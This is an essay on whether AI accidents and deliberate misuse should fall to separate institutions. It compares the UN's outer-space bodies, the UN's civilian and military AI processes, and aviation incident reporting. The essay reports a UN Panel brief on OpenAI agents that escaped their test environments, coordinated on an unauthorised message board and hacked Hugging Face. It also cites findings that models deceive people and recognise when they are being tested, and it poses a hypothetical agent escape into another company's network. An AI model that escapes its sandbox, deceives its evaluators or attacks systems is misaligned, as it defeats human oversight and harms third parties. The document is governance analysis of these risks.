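# Should AI accidents and deliberate misuse of AI be governed by separate institutions?

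## Accident, misuse and the two UN systems for outer space

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems can cause harm by accident, and people can use them to cause harm on purpose. Governments can make one institution responsible for preventing accidents and another for preventing misuse, which is roughly how the United Nations has handled outer space for more than forty years. They can also make a single institution responsible for both, or require two institutions to work together.

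UN member states are making this choice now. On 25 November 2026 the General Assembly's Second Committee, which handles economic questions, approved a draft resolution on AI governance that covers only non-military uses. The vote was 79 to 57 with 47 abstentions, and the United States and the European Union objected, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026). States discuss weapons in other talks. Stop Killer Robots reported the same autumn that 163 states supported a General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons (*163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*). Divisions of this kind can last. The Cold War produced the one in space, which is still in place.

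### Accident and misuse

From here on, "accident" means harm from an AI system that no person intended. The standard example is a self-driving car that crashes because its software misread the road. *Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019) gave this example in an early statement of the distinction between accidents and misuse. The term also covers harm from a system that acts against the intentions of its developer or user, so any harm done by an AI agent that escapes its operators' control is an accident, even if the agent's behaviour looks purposeful.

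Misuse is harm that a person, group or state deliberately causes with an AI system. Zwetsloot and Dafoe give the example of deepfakes, which are realistic but synthetic recordings or images, used in automated phishing attacks. The term applies here whether or not the harm is lawful, so it includes an army killing enemy soldiers with an AI-guided weapon.

The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a scientific review that governments commissioned at the first AI Safety Summit, uses nearly the same pair of categories. Its glossary defines malicious use as "employing AI to intentionally cause harm" and malfunctioning as a failure to operate as the developer or user intended. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses both categories alongside a third, systemic risks, which covers effects of wide adoption such as job losses. Zwetsloot and Dafoe had objected in 2019 that some harms fit neither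 accident nor misuse.

One reason to have different specialists for accidents and misuse is that a defence that works against chance fails against an opponent who adapts to it, even if the damage is identical. Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025) illustrate this in *AI Safety vs. AI Security* with a message that Alice sends to Bob. Noise on the line may garble the message, so Alice attaches a checksum, a short number computed from the text. Bob computes the number again from what he received, and if the two differ he knows that something went wrong. The checksum is useless if Eve alters the message on purpose, because she can compute a new one to match her altered text. To detect Eve's changes, Alice needs a code that depends on a secret key Eve does not have.

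Lin and colleagues, though, define AI security more narrowly than misuse, as the protection of an AI system from attack, such as theft of the model or poisoning of its training data. Misuse is an attack that uses an AI system, which may be working perfectly. An attacker who tricks a model into writing malicious code is both attacking the system and misusing it.

The term "AI safety" is even looser. Lin and colleagues point out that the 2025 *International AI Safety Report* includes malicious use under it, so a body with "AI safety" in its name may spend much of its time on deliberate misuse. Here, "safety body" means an institution mandated to prevent unintended harm, and "security body" means one mandated to prevent or limit deliberate harm, including the use of weapons.

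### The same pair in orbit

Space diplomats also distinguish safety from security. *What's in a word?* (2023), an essay by Laetitia Cesari for the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), defines space safety as the result of measures against malfunction and accidental damage, whether a space object causes the damage or suffers it. Manufacturing defects, computing errors and collisions with debris are all safety matters. The essay defines space security as the protection of a space object against intentional acts by outsiders, such as a missile strike or a cyberattack on a satellite.

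*To Space Security and Beyond* (Erickson and Azcárate Ortega, 2023), another UNIDIR study, explains that delegates call dangers to safety "risks" and dangers to security "threats". Risks include natural events such as geomagnetic storms. Threats are harder to establish because this requires judging another actor's purpose, and states with different interests judge it differently.

A single gap in knowledge can be both a safety problem and a security problem. In Cesari's example, poor information about how many satellites are in orbit and where they are reduces safety by making accidental collisions more likely. Poor information about what a given satellite can do is a security problem because its owner may gain an advantage by keeping rivals uncertain.

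### Vienna and Geneva

Every UN member state sits in the General Assembly, which prepares most of its decisions in six main committees, two of which are relevant to space. The First Committee deals with disarmament and international security. The Fourth Committee covers peaceful uses of space, although its title, "Special Political and Decolonization", doesn't mention them.

The forum for those peaceful uses is the Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space (COPUOS), which meets in Vienna. The Assembly set it up as a temporary committee in 1958, a year after the Soviet Union launched the first satellite, and made it permanent in 1959. Its mandate has four parts, which UNOOSA's *Introduction to the Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space* (2025), a briefing by the UN Office for Outer Space Affairs, sets out:

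- to review international cooperation in the peaceful uses of space;
- to identify space activities that the UN could undertake;
- to encourage research and the exchange of information about it;
- to study the legal problems that space exploration raises.

This list does not include accidents. COPUOS became the safety body for space because states came to treat safety as part of peaceful use. It has since produced voluntary guidelines on debris and the long-term sustainability of space activities.

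COPUOS began with 18 members. By mid-2026 it had 110, along with 62 permanent observers (Martinez, *COPUOS at a turning point*, 2026). The UN General Assembly decides who may join, and it last enlarged the committee on 5 December 2025 (*Increase in the membership of the Committee on the Peaceful Uses*, 2025). A scientific and technical subcommittee and a legal subcommittee do the detailed work early in the year. The full committee meets in June and reports to the Fourth Committee in the autumn, and the Assembly acts on the result in December.

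The Conference on Disarmament (CD) in Geneva handles weapons in space. According to UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, a special session of the General Assembly recognised it in 1978 as the world's single multilateral forum for negotiating disarmament. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's reference page *Conference on Disarmament (CD)* dates its founding to 1979. It succeeded a series of Geneva negotiating bodies going back to 1960. It started with 40 members, according to UNODA, and now has 65, including the nuclear-weapon states. Other states may ask to take part as non-members, and fifty did so in 2019.

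The CD negotiates treaties on weapons of many kinds, and the prevention of an arms race in outer space (PAROS) is one of seven items on its agenda. The 1967 Outer Space Treaty, the founding agreement of space law, bans nuclear weapons and other weapons of mass destruction from orbit, but many states feared that it still allowed conventional weapons aimed at satellites. In response, the Assembly adopted its first two PAROS resolutions in 1981, and the CD took up the item a year later.

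COPUOS is an organ of the Assembly. The CD is more independent. According to the Acronym Institute, a disarmament research group, it sets its own rules of procedure and agenda, and it reports to the Assembly every year but need not act on the Assembly's recommendations. States outside the CD can discuss space weapons in the First Committee, which debates arms control and recommends resolutions to the full Assembly, according to the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *United Nations (UN) Disarmament and International Security Committee (First Committee)* (2015). The UN can also set up temporary groups, and Reitmann (2025), in *The History of PAROS*, lists one on PAROS that runs from 2025 to 2028.

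### Consensus and voting

COPUOS and the CD both decide by consensus. COPUOS members agreed on this practice on 19 March 1962. Rule 18 of the CD's rules of procedure requires it to "conduct its work and adopt its decisions by consensus".

Consensus requires slightly less than the "100 percent agreement" Martinez describes. The chair asks whether any delegation objects, and if none does, the decision passes without anyone having to vote for it. A state can therefore let through a text it dislikes without endorsing it, but a single objection blocks the decision. The Acronym Institute notes that CD members read rule 18 as giving each of them a veto, and the CD has been in deadlock for most of the past three decades.

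The General Assembly, by contrast, can decide by vote. Its members often adopt texts without one, but any member can ask for a vote, which is then decided by a majority of those voting yes or no, or by two thirds on questions that the UN Charter classes as important. In 2015 the Assembly adopted a resolution against the first placement of weapons in space by 129 votes to 4, with 46 abstentions. Under a consensus rule, any one of those four states could have blocked it. The Assembly routinely votes on security. According to the United Nations' *Threat of Mass-Destruction Weapons in Space, New Technology in Military Domain*, it held nearly 200 votes in December 2024 to pass 72 First Committee texts. The AI draft of November 2026 passed in the Second Committee with 57 states against it.

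The Assembly decides by vote, but most of its resolutions are only recommendations, and a state that voted no can carry on as before. A treaty from the CD binds every state that ratifies it, which is much of the reason states are so unwilling to give up their veto there.

### Three lines that people confuse

The division between safety in Vienna and security in Geneva is less clear-cut than it has looked so far, because people who describe it tend to conflate three questions: whether anyone intended the harm, whether the user was civilian or military, and which forum has the mandate.

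The word "peaceful" can mislead readers because, as Erickson and Azcárate Ortega point out, the UN space treaties use it to mean "non-aggressive" rather than "civilian". On that reading, a military communications satellite can be a peaceful use of space. The division between the UN forums also does not exactly match the line between safety and security. States negotiated the Outer Space Treaty under COPUOS, the body for peaceful uses, including its ban on nuclear weapons in orbit, which is an arms control rule.

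Translation adds to the confusion, because Spanish and Russian each have a single word for safety and security. French has two, but *sécurité de l'espace* means space safety and *sûreté de l'espace* means space security, the reverse of what an English speaker would guess. Usage varies even in English. A 2022 commentary in The Strategist, an Australian policy journal, defined security by capabilities, such as who owns anti-satellite missiles, and safety by behaviour, such as whether states act responsibly. A pledge to stop testing anti-satellite missiles counts as safety under that definition but as security under UNIDIR's.

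It helps to put intent on one axis and the user on the other.

| | Accident | Deliberate harm |
|---|---|---|
| **Civilian user** | Space: a commercial satellite fails and drifts into another. AI: a self-driving car misreads the road and crashes. | Space: an operator uses a debris-removal craft to wreck someone else's satellite. AI: criminals use deepfakes for phishing. |
| **Military user** | Space: a military satellite collides with a piece of debris. AI: an autonomous weapon mistakes a civilian vehicle for a target. | Space: Russia's cyberattack on the KA-SAT satellite network in February 2022. AI: an army attacks with autonomous weapons. |

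The debris-removal case is hypothetical, but it comes up often in arguments over space weapons. Reitmann explains that a craft with a robotic arm for clearing junk could also displace or destroy a working satellite, though nobody designed it as a weapon. The KA-SAT attack was a real event that interrupted the control of 5,800 wind turbines in Germany and cut off internet access for tens of thousands of people across Europe. It belongs in the military row because of who carried it out. Sorting by victim would put it in the civilian row, since a company, ViaSat, owned the network and civilians suffered much of the damage.

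Separate bodies for accidents and misuse would each take one column of this grid, whereas the UN has divided AI by row, into civilian and military. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) confines a new scientific panel and a new global dialogue on AI to "the non-military domain", and its *Artificial intelligence in the military domain and its implications* leaves out civilian AI. Both schemes separate the car crash from the army's attack, but they disagree about the other two AI cases. Dividing by intent would send criminals with deepfakes to a security body, while the UN puts them on the civilian track. The weapon that mistakes its target would count as an accident under the first scheme, but it falls on the UN's military track.

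An expert study from outside the UN divides the field in the same way. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), whose co-leads work at two Chinese institutions and the University of Cambridge, treats criminal misuse and loss of control as one set of risks and leaves out military AI.

The space system falls somewhere between dividing harm by intent and dividing it by user. Its labels, "peaceful uses" and "arms race", sound like civilian and military, but delegates in Vienna can discuss debris without asking whether the satellite it hits belongs to an air force. Space is therefore better evidence than the AI tracks of what happens when institutions divide harm by intent, though it only approximates that division. The AI tracks are better evidence of the effects of dividing harm by user.

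### What "separate" can mean

Institutions can be separate in five ways that matter, and COPUOS and the CD are separate in only some of them.

- Mandates: each body has its own subject. COPUOS has peaceful uses, and the CD has arms.
- Members: different states sit in each. COPUOS has 110 members and the CD 65, but the major space powers belong to both, so the states with the most satellites and the most weapons meet each other in Vienna and in Geneva.
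- Decision rules: one body might vote while the other needs consensus. These two both need consensus.
- Staff: the Office for Outer Space Affairs serves COPUOS, and the Geneva branch of the disarmament office serves the CD. An engineer who advises one has no standing role in the other.
- Legal instruments: each body might work from its own treaties. Here they share one, since the Outer Space Treaty is the basis for the work in Vienna and the starting point for every PAROS debate.

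A proposal for "separate bodies" for AI could mean any combination of these, and the combinations would work differently. Two bodies with the same members and the same veto may well deadlock over the same disputes, whatever their mandates. Separate bodies can also keep formal ties. For example, the First and Fourth Committees hold joint panel discussions on challenges to space security and sustainability. Bodies are linked if they have ties like these or stronger ones, such as shared technical staff or a duty to refer cases to each other.

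## How the United Nations has divided AI into civilian and military tracks

Two UN General Assembly resolutions address military and civilian AI separately. Resolution 79/239 of December 2024 concerns AI in the military domain and "does not cover artificial intelligence in the civilian domain". Eight months later, resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025), created a scientific panel and an annual dialogue on AI governance. Its preamble describes the activities of both as "limited to the non-military domain".

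The clause is easy to miss because it is in the preamble, which normally holds background and reasons, and none of the resolution's twelve numbered paragraphs mentions military use. The resolution also does not define "military domain" or include a test for cases that could plausibly belong to either track, such as an army renting a commercial chatbot to summarise intelligence reports.

### The Panel and the Dialogue

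The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, who serve three-year terms in a personal capacity. The Secretary-General proposes them and the General Assembly appoints them, and no more than two may share a nationality or an affiliation. The Panel produces one report a year summarising existing research on AI's opportunities, risks and impacts, and it can add shorter briefs on particular themes. The resolution requires the report to be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", so the Panel can describe a danger but can't tell governments how to respond.

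The Panel presents its report at the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which lasts up to two days a year and alternates between Geneva and New York. Companies, researchers and campaign groups attend alongside governments. The resolution lists seven subjects for the Dialogue, including the safety of AI systems, human rights, open-source software and the gap in technical capacity between richer and poorer countries. The Dialogue doesn't negotiate, but its two co-chairs, one from a developed and one from a developing country, write a summary. In 2027 the co-chairs will also consult governments on shared priorities, to contribute to a review of the Global Digital Compact. The Assembly first committed itself to both the Panel and the Dialogue in that 2024 agreement on digital cooperation, and it may decide during the review whether to continue their terms of reference.

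The first Dialogue took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. More than 4,200 people from nearly 170 states took part, according to *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), an analysis on EJIL: Talk!, the blog of the European Journal of International Law. The analysis reviews the delegations' statements and finds little common ground on principles. The European Union, Australia and Uruguay appealed to human rights law, for instance, while the Group of 77 and China, a bloc of developing countries, didn't mention human rights. *Dialogue as Governance* identifies access to AI technology as the subject on which states might commit to something. Participants often called for some coordination of rules but said very little about which forum should stop AI from endangering peace or security.

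Some speakers went beyond the non-military limit. Global Issues' *From AI to 'killer robots'* (2026) reported that the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, spoke in his opening speech about autonomous weapons and civilian AI chips reaching the battlefield. Others raised misuse by civilians, which is within the Dialogue's remit. Annalena Baerbock, the President of the General Assembly, spoke of the "sinister uses" of AI and cited a figure that 99 per cent of deepfakes are sexual.

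The Panel has addressed both accidents and misuse, warning in June 2026 that AI might do catastrophic damage by itself or in the hands of people with bad intentions, as Global Issues reports. Its co-chair, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, told the Dialogue that tests had shown the most advanced models could deceive people and recognise when they were being tested.

In September, a Panel brief on AI agents whose behaviour departs from what their developers want gave a more detailed account. It described an incident two months earlier in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke out of their test environments, coordinated through an unauthorised message board and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) summarises it. To Hugging Face, the incident would have looked like any other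 cyberattack, but it still counts as an accident because no person intended it.

### The military processes

Military AI has no counterpart to the Panel and the Dialogue. States discuss it in several forums with overlapping memberships, and only some of these forums are part of the UN.

The Assembly's own work began with resolution 79/239. The First Committee approved the draft by 165 votes to 2 (Russia and North Korea), with 6 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *Fourteen New Drafts, Including on Implications of Artificial Intelligence in Military Domain*. The resolution encouraged states to address dangers such as arms races, miscalculation and the spread of military AI to armed groups. In 2025 the Secretary-General published his first report on the subject, as Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin note in *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*. That December the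 Assembly voted 167 to 5, by the United Nations' count, to adopt a follow-up, resolution 80/58, which provided for three days of talks.

Those talks, officially "informal exchanges", ran from 15 to 17 June 2026 in Geneva and were the first UN meeting devoted to military AI as a whole. According to *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (Klare, 2026), experts briefed delegates on systems already in use, including the Maven Smart System, which helped US forces identify targets in Iran earlier that year. Many participants worried about unintended harm. Faster decisions leave commanders less time to think, and software errors or malfunctions could then kill civilians or escalate a conflict. The proposed remedies ranged from a binding ban on AI in targeting systems to voluntary exchanges of information. Delegates didn't agree on any of these remedies, but they largely supported further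 talks.

According to Just Security's *AI in the Military Domain*, most of the states there wanted a permanent UN process, and many favoured an open-ended working group. Several wanted to confine it to a few topics, such as confidence-building measures or the design of responsible systems.

The First Committee was due to meet in October 2026, but the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), who discuss autonomous weapons separately, wouldn't decide the future of their own talks until November. The Netherlands and South Korea, which sponsor the military AI resolution, therefore had to either propose a wider working group without knowing whether it would duplicate the CCW talks or wait a year. The CCW parties eventually agreed to further talks without a firm commitment to restrict the weapons, as Arab News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*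 (2026) reported. It is unclear what, if anything, the First Committee decided about the wider working group.

The Netherlands has also set up a forum outside the UN, the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). States, companies and researchers have met in The Hague, in Seoul and, in February 2026, in A Coruña in Spain. Only 35 of the 80 states at A Coruña signed the final recommendations, and the United States and China did not, according to Ermert (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*. The recommendations were fairly mild, asking governments to assess risks more thoroughly and to document decisions so that someone remains accountable for what an automated weapon does. The Dutch defence ministry's chief information officer called it outdated to require that a human always trigger the weapon. Kenya will host the next summit in April 2027.

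The United States had its own initiative, the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy. It attracted considerable support from like-minded states, but Just Security reports that Washington has suspended work on it.

The newest addition is UNIDIR's Centre of Excellence on AI, Peace and Security, a research centre that opened on 17 June 2026, the last day of the Geneva exchanges. In October UNIDIR announced three more projects, which ABC News' *New UN initiative will aim to tackle the military uses of AI* (2026) describes: a forum on military AI for participants from every relevant sector, a set of voluntary guidelines for companies, and work on the misuse of AI by armed groups. UNIDIR's director, Robin Geiss, was vague about what the forum would do. He said that the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France had all helped to fund the centre. That is more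 agreement than any of the intergovernmental talks have produced, though a research centre is easy for these states to support because it can't bind them to anything.

### What the United States, Russia and China want

The United States voted for the military AI resolution in 2024. In 2025 it joined Russia, Israel, North Korea and Burundi in voting against the successor resolution. According to Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, the US delegation objected that the later text might lead to "a global governance" regime. The United States then did not attend the June exchanges. It also opposed putting emerging technologies on the agenda of the UN Disarmament Commission, a deliberative body open to all UN members. As a result, the commission could meet only informally in 2026.

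The American objection extends to the civilian track. When the Assembly approved the 40-member Panel in February 2026, only the United States and Paraguay voted no, according to Broadband Breakfast's *UN Approves Scientific Panel on Impact of AI, U.S. Votes 'No'* (2026). The United States does cooperate on AI in narrower settings, such as the limited deal on AI incidents it reached with China in September.

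Russia voted against both military resolutions but came to Geneva and submitted a working paper. Just Security reports that Russia would accept a dialogue on military AI if all the major powers took part and decisions were made by consensus, which would give Russia a veto. Klare found Russia's representative "adamantly opposed" to binding measures. REAIM's organisers had not invited Russia, which called REAIM "destructive". Russia is more active on the civilian side. Kommersant's *Зампостпреда при ООН* (2026) reported that Russia drafted the resolution that the Second Committee approved in November 2026.

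China has been the most favourable of the three towards the UN. It voted for resolution 80/58, attended the exchanges and supports both a new UN process and a binding agreement on autonomous weapons. But Just Security expects China to be cautious about anything that would limit its own forces, and China's refusal to sign at A Coruña is consistent with this.

Other nuclear powers have also been reluctant. In the same session as resolution 80/58, the Assembly adopted a text demanding human control over nuclear command systems, including those that use AI. The United Nations recorded 118 votes in favour, 9 against and 44 abstentions, and Britain and France joined the United States and Russia in voting no. They may have objected more to the disarmament language than to human control, since the demand applied "pending the total elimination of nuclear weapons".

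### Why states accepted the non-military limit

Governments have not made their reasons for the limit public, so any explanation has to start from how the wording of resolution 79/325 changed across its published drafts over the summer of 2025.

- In June, the second revision of the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities* (2025) mentioned the non-military domain only in its description of the Global Digital Compact.
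- On 24 June, the next United Nations draft applied the limit to the resolution itself, which now "focuses on" non-military AI.
- On 17 July, a further United Nations draft extended it to the activities of the Panel and the Dialogue. The Assembly adopted that wording in August.

The last change matters most because the July wording makes it much harder for the scientists to cite, for example, evidence about failures in military systems. A resolution that merely focused on civilian AI might have left them free to do so.

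The new bodies are limited to non-military AI probably partly because they came out of the Compact, which had already confined itself to non-military matters. By then, military AI also had its own resolution, with a clause leaving civilian AI to others, so a delegate could present the limit as a routine administrative matter. But neither reason explains why the wording became stricter twice in a few weeks. If the limit had simply been carried over from the Compact, the early June text would have stayed as it was.

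More likely, some governments pressed for the stricter wording and the rest accepted it to avoid a vote. UN General Assembly records show that the resolution passed without one. The governments that pressed for it probably wanted to prevent a report on military AI by 40 independent scientists, which they could not have blocked. According to Just Security, many of the major military states want to keep the autonomous weapons talks in the CCW, where any of them can block a result. This explanation is still an inference, and we can't tell from it which states pressed for the wording.

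If the exclusion was a concession to secure agreement, it did little to win over the United States, which voted against the Panel six months later even though the exclusion was still in place. The United States objected to the UN governing AI at all.

### Where each process falls

Each of these processes falls in either the civilian or the military row of the grid of users and intentions, but spans more than one column.

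| Process | User | Accidents raised there | Deliberate harm raised there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific Panel | Civilian | Agents that broke out of OpenAI's tests | Catastrophic harm by malicious users |
| Global Dialogue | Civilian | Models that deceive their testers | Sexual deepfakes |
| June 2026 exchanges | Military | Software errors, unintended escalation | AI-assisted targeting in war |
| REAIM summits | Military | Gaps in risk assessment | Poisoning of military data sets |
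| UNIDIR centre | Military | Gradual loss of human control | Use of AI by armed groups |

The UN has two sets of talks on AI, one for civilian users and one for military users, and each deals with both accidents and deliberate misuse. The UN therefore has neither a safety body nor a security body for AI, in the sense used here.

Armed groups' use of AI is hard to assign to either track. UNIDIR treats it as a military question, but a group that plans an attack with an ordinary commercial chatbot looks much like the malicious users the Panel warned about.

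### The Security Council and Guterres's framework

The Security Council belongs to neither track, and the non-military clause doesn't bind it. On 23 September 2026 it held its first meeting on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, including loss of human control. France, which chaired, had to justify the Council's involvement and did so by arguing that AI makes dangerous cyber, biological and chemical expertise easier to obtain, according to the Center on International Cooperation. France thus used the risk of misuse to bring a risk of accidents before a body responsible for security. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, replied that international dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance".

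Two months later, Guterres called for something close to what Kratsios had ruled out. At an AI safety summit in Barbados on 23 November, he asked states to agree within a year on a multilateral framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that he also wanted credible ways to evaluate powerful systems and more openness about serious incidents and near misses. States could start by agreeing on safety measures, a testing regime and basic oversight requirements, according to The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026).

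It is unclear whether the framework would cover military AI. Guterres called for action against autonomous weapons in the same speech, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026). Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reports his address to the Security Council the next day. He presented the Panel and the Dialogue as the way to build cooperation on common baselines for the most advanced systems and common methods of verifying risks. He asked states to negotiate a separate binding agreement on autonomous weapons, and also warned that the line between civilian and military uses "is blurring".

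Together, the two speeches describe a framework developed from the civilian track, with a separate treaty for at least one military subject. Guterres didn't say the framework should exclude armies. But if states build it on the Panel and the Dialogue, it too will be limited to civilian AI unless the Assembly changes the mandate. The Assembly's first scheduled opportunity to do so is the review of the Global Digital Compact, in the session that opens in September 2027, about two months before his deadline. Guterres's term ends in December 2026, so his successor will have to make the case.

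## The case for separate institutions

Proponents of separate institutions make five arguments, but they don't all want to separate the same things. Some would separate accidental from deliberate harm, and others would separate civilian from military AI. One argument is mainly for keeping the people who investigate failures separate from the people who punish those responsible.

### 1. Insulation

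Cesari makes this argument about space in an essay for UNIDIR. States need common technical rules on matters such as debris, even if they object to each other's weapons. If the same meeting handles both subjects, a dispute over anti-satellite missiles can also block the debris rules, especially where every member has a veto. Cesari argues that distinguishing safety from security let states write guidelines on the long-term sustainability of space activities without taking up questions that might have ended in "a political impasse".

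By the same reasoning, governments could agree on what counts as a serious AI incident, or on how to test whether a model evades its monitors, before they settle anything about autonomous weapons. The UN's Panel and Dialogue are limited to non-military AI, which fits this reasoning, whatever the states behind that limit intended.

This argument requires only two separate agendas, and the same diplomats could attend both meetings. It also holds if the two subjects are connected. Cesari describes a loop in which destroying a satellite makes orbit more dangerous for everyone, which can in turn raise tension between rivals.

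### 2. Expertise

Lin and colleagues used the checksum example to show why a defence against chance fails against an opponent, and they apply the same distinction to research and regulation. For a self-driving car, a safety engineer checks whether it can still detect the road in a sudden downpour, while a security engineer checks whether someone could spoof its GPS signal or disable its brakes remotely. In a hospital, the safety engineer would look for image flaws that make an AI system misread X-rays, and the security engineer for an attacker who has poisoned the training data to skew diagnoses. They think regulation should reflect this difference, with safety rules that emphasise testing before release and security rules that require cybersecurity standards and incident response plans.

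Dealing with misuse takes different skills from preventing accidents. Finding out who is behind a deepfake fraud, or whether an armed group is using a chatbot to plan an attack, takes police officers and intelligence analysts. An agency that tests software is unlikely to employ many of them. On this argument, a body with both jobs would tend to neglect the one its senior staff understood less well.

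Lin and colleagues want separate concepts for accidents and misuse but a single framework for managing both, with mixed teams and tests that look for accidental failures and vulnerabilities together. One of their reasons is that an attacker can disable a safety mechanism, so whoever maintains the mechanism has to understand attacks.

*For Policy's Sake*, a LessWrong forum post by a lawyer who works on AI governance for a large European company, comes closer to an argument about institutions. The lawyer asks regulators to distinguish safety from security so that they can assign duties correctly. Officials who treat adversarial testing (deliberately trying to make a model fail) as purely a security matter may overlook its value in preventing harm to people. The lawyer concedes that a rigid distinction could create silos.

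### 3. Openness

Accident investigators want to publish what they find so that everyone who operates the same equipment can fix the same fault. They also need the people involved to talk freely about their mistakes, which people are more willing to do if they won't be punished. Work on misuse often needs secrecy and the threat of punishment instead, because an account of how someone got a model to help with a weapon would be useful to the next person who tried, and a promise not to punish would protect the culprit. Lin and colleagues describe a technical version of the same conflict, in which transparency that helps engineers debug a model can also show attackers where it is weak.

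The AI proposal closest to this argument is Chatzipanagiotis's, which *Beyond Training* (2026) summarises. It would bring two aviation practices to the EU's AI Act by separating incident reports from legal liability and setting up independent investigation authorities. Separating investigation from punishment is not quite the same as separating accidents from misuse, but the two overlap because a promise not to punish makes sense mainly for people who meant no harm.

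#### What happens to a report when its reader has other jobs

American aviation shows how such a scheme can work. In December 1974, TWA Flight 514 descended too early on its way into Dulles Airport, near Washington, and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain. According to *ASRS*, NASA's history of the Aviation Safety Reporting System set up after the crash, the crew told their company, which warned its own pilots, but nobody had a way to warn other airlines.

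The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) wanted a national reporting scheme but recognised that pilots wouldn't trust one run by the agency that could suspend their licences. It had tried to run a similar programme itself about a year earlier, without result. It therefore asked NASA, which has no regulatory power over pilots, to receive the reports. The scheme opened in April 1976 and had taken in more than 558,000 reports by 2002.

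*Aviation Safety Reporting System* (Hooey, 2021) describes how NASA handles pilots' reports. A pilot writes an account of what went wrong and puts their name and contact details on a strip at the top of the form. Two experts read the report within three days to see whether it calls for an urgent warning. NASA returns the strip to the pilot as proof of filing and keeps no record of who sent it. Staff also remove identifying details from the account before adding it to a public database, where airports appear as "ZZZ" (AOPA, *Secret is safe*).

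Federal rules forbid the FAA to use these reports for enforcement. If the FAA learns of a violation another way, it still waives the penalty as long as the violation was inadvertent, the pilot filed a report within ten days, and the FAA has found no other violation by that pilot in the previous five years. The scheme excludes crimes. It also excludes accidents as aviation law defines them, so many of its reports concern near misses and hazards.

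Suppose the United States, China and several other governments set up a shared scheme like this for AI. A Chinese developer then discovers that one of its agents has escaped a test environment through an unknown flaw in widely used software and entered another company's network. A useful report would describe the flaw, the steps the agent took and how long the developer's monitoring took to detect the escape. Other developers could then check their own systems.

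If the office that receives the report also does intelligence work, it would learn of an unpatched flaw that its own hackers could exploit and get a good idea of how well a Chinese model can attack a network. If the office also enforces sanctions, a routine detail, such as which chips the agent was running on, could become evidence against the developer. The developer's lawyers would probably advise reporting as little as possible, or nothing.

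A Chinese developer could reasonably worry that sharing safety information would help the US government. Chow (2026) reports in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* that former US officials think AI safety talks give Washington valuable insight into Beijing's advances and vulnerabilities. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) points out that fear of exposing trade secrets can also discourage reporting.

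A legal duty to report would only partly help. The EU's AI Act requires companies to notify the authorities of a serious incident within two days if it badly disrupts critical infrastructure, ten days if someone dies and fifteen days otherwise. But *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) notes that the Act's definition mostly covers harm that has already happened and leaves out near misses. If the escaped agent did no serious damage, the EU's duty wouldn't apply, and regulators would depend on what the developer volunteered.

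Existing AI schemes often mix accidents and misuse. Under California's SB 53, as Sidhu and colleagues describe it, reports of stolen model weights and of loss of control both go to the Office of Emergency Services, at least where someone has died or been hurt. The OECD's reporting form lists both intentional misuse and human error as possible causes. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) cites NASA's scheme as a way to encourage reporting, but also says agencies may share summaries of common incidents with enforcement bodies.

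The aviation example supports a barrier between incident reports and anyone who might use them against the reporter. A separate institution is one way to build that barrier, though the separation in aviation is incomplete because the FAA funds the scheme and receives its safety warnings. The EU's aviation rules make reporting a legal duty, require names to be removed, and include a "just culture", in which authorities don't punish honest mistakes. *Beyond Predictable Paths* suggests a similar approach for the AI Act.

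### 4. Participation

A government that refuses to discuss limits on its weapons may still join a forum on accidents, because accidents could harm it too and it has less to give up by attending. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) describes a Cold War precedent. In the early 1960s, the United States shared with the Soviet Union the basic designs of devices that prevent unauthorised nuclear detonations. Both sides wanted to avoid accidental escalation, and the devices were simple enough to explain without revealing sensitive information about the weapons.

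Bucknall and colleagues then ask whether cooperation in each of four areas of AI safety work could advance dangerous capabilities, expose secrets or give a rival an opportunity to do harm. Cooperation looks relatively easy on shared protocols, including common standards for incident reporting, and on research into ways to verify claims about AI systems. It looks harder on joint infrastructure and joint evaluations. Testing whether a model could help build a biological weapon, for example, involves information that governments guard closely.

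This partly supports a division by intent, because the biological weapons test is about misuse. But Bucknall and colleagues also think rivals could agree on standards for protecting model weights from theft, which is a security matter. They sort the work by how sensitive the information is and don't propose separate institutions.

AI companies might support strong international rules to avoid a public backlash after a competitor's failure. Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, point to nuclear power, where Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima changed how the public saw the whole industry.

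The September 2026 deal between the United States and China is better evidence that rivals will meet under the name of safety than that they need misuse kept off the agenda. The two governments agreed on a channel for AI incidents and, separately, on a memorandum about crisis communications between their militaries, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). The AI channel may not be limited to accidents. Lim and Kok (2026), in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, described the proposal as a system for AI incidents that threaten national security. Washington also wanted to use the talks to cooperate on monitoring AI-directed cyberattacks, which are a form of misuse, according to Reuters' *US, China Gear Up For Mid-September AI Safety Talks* (2026).

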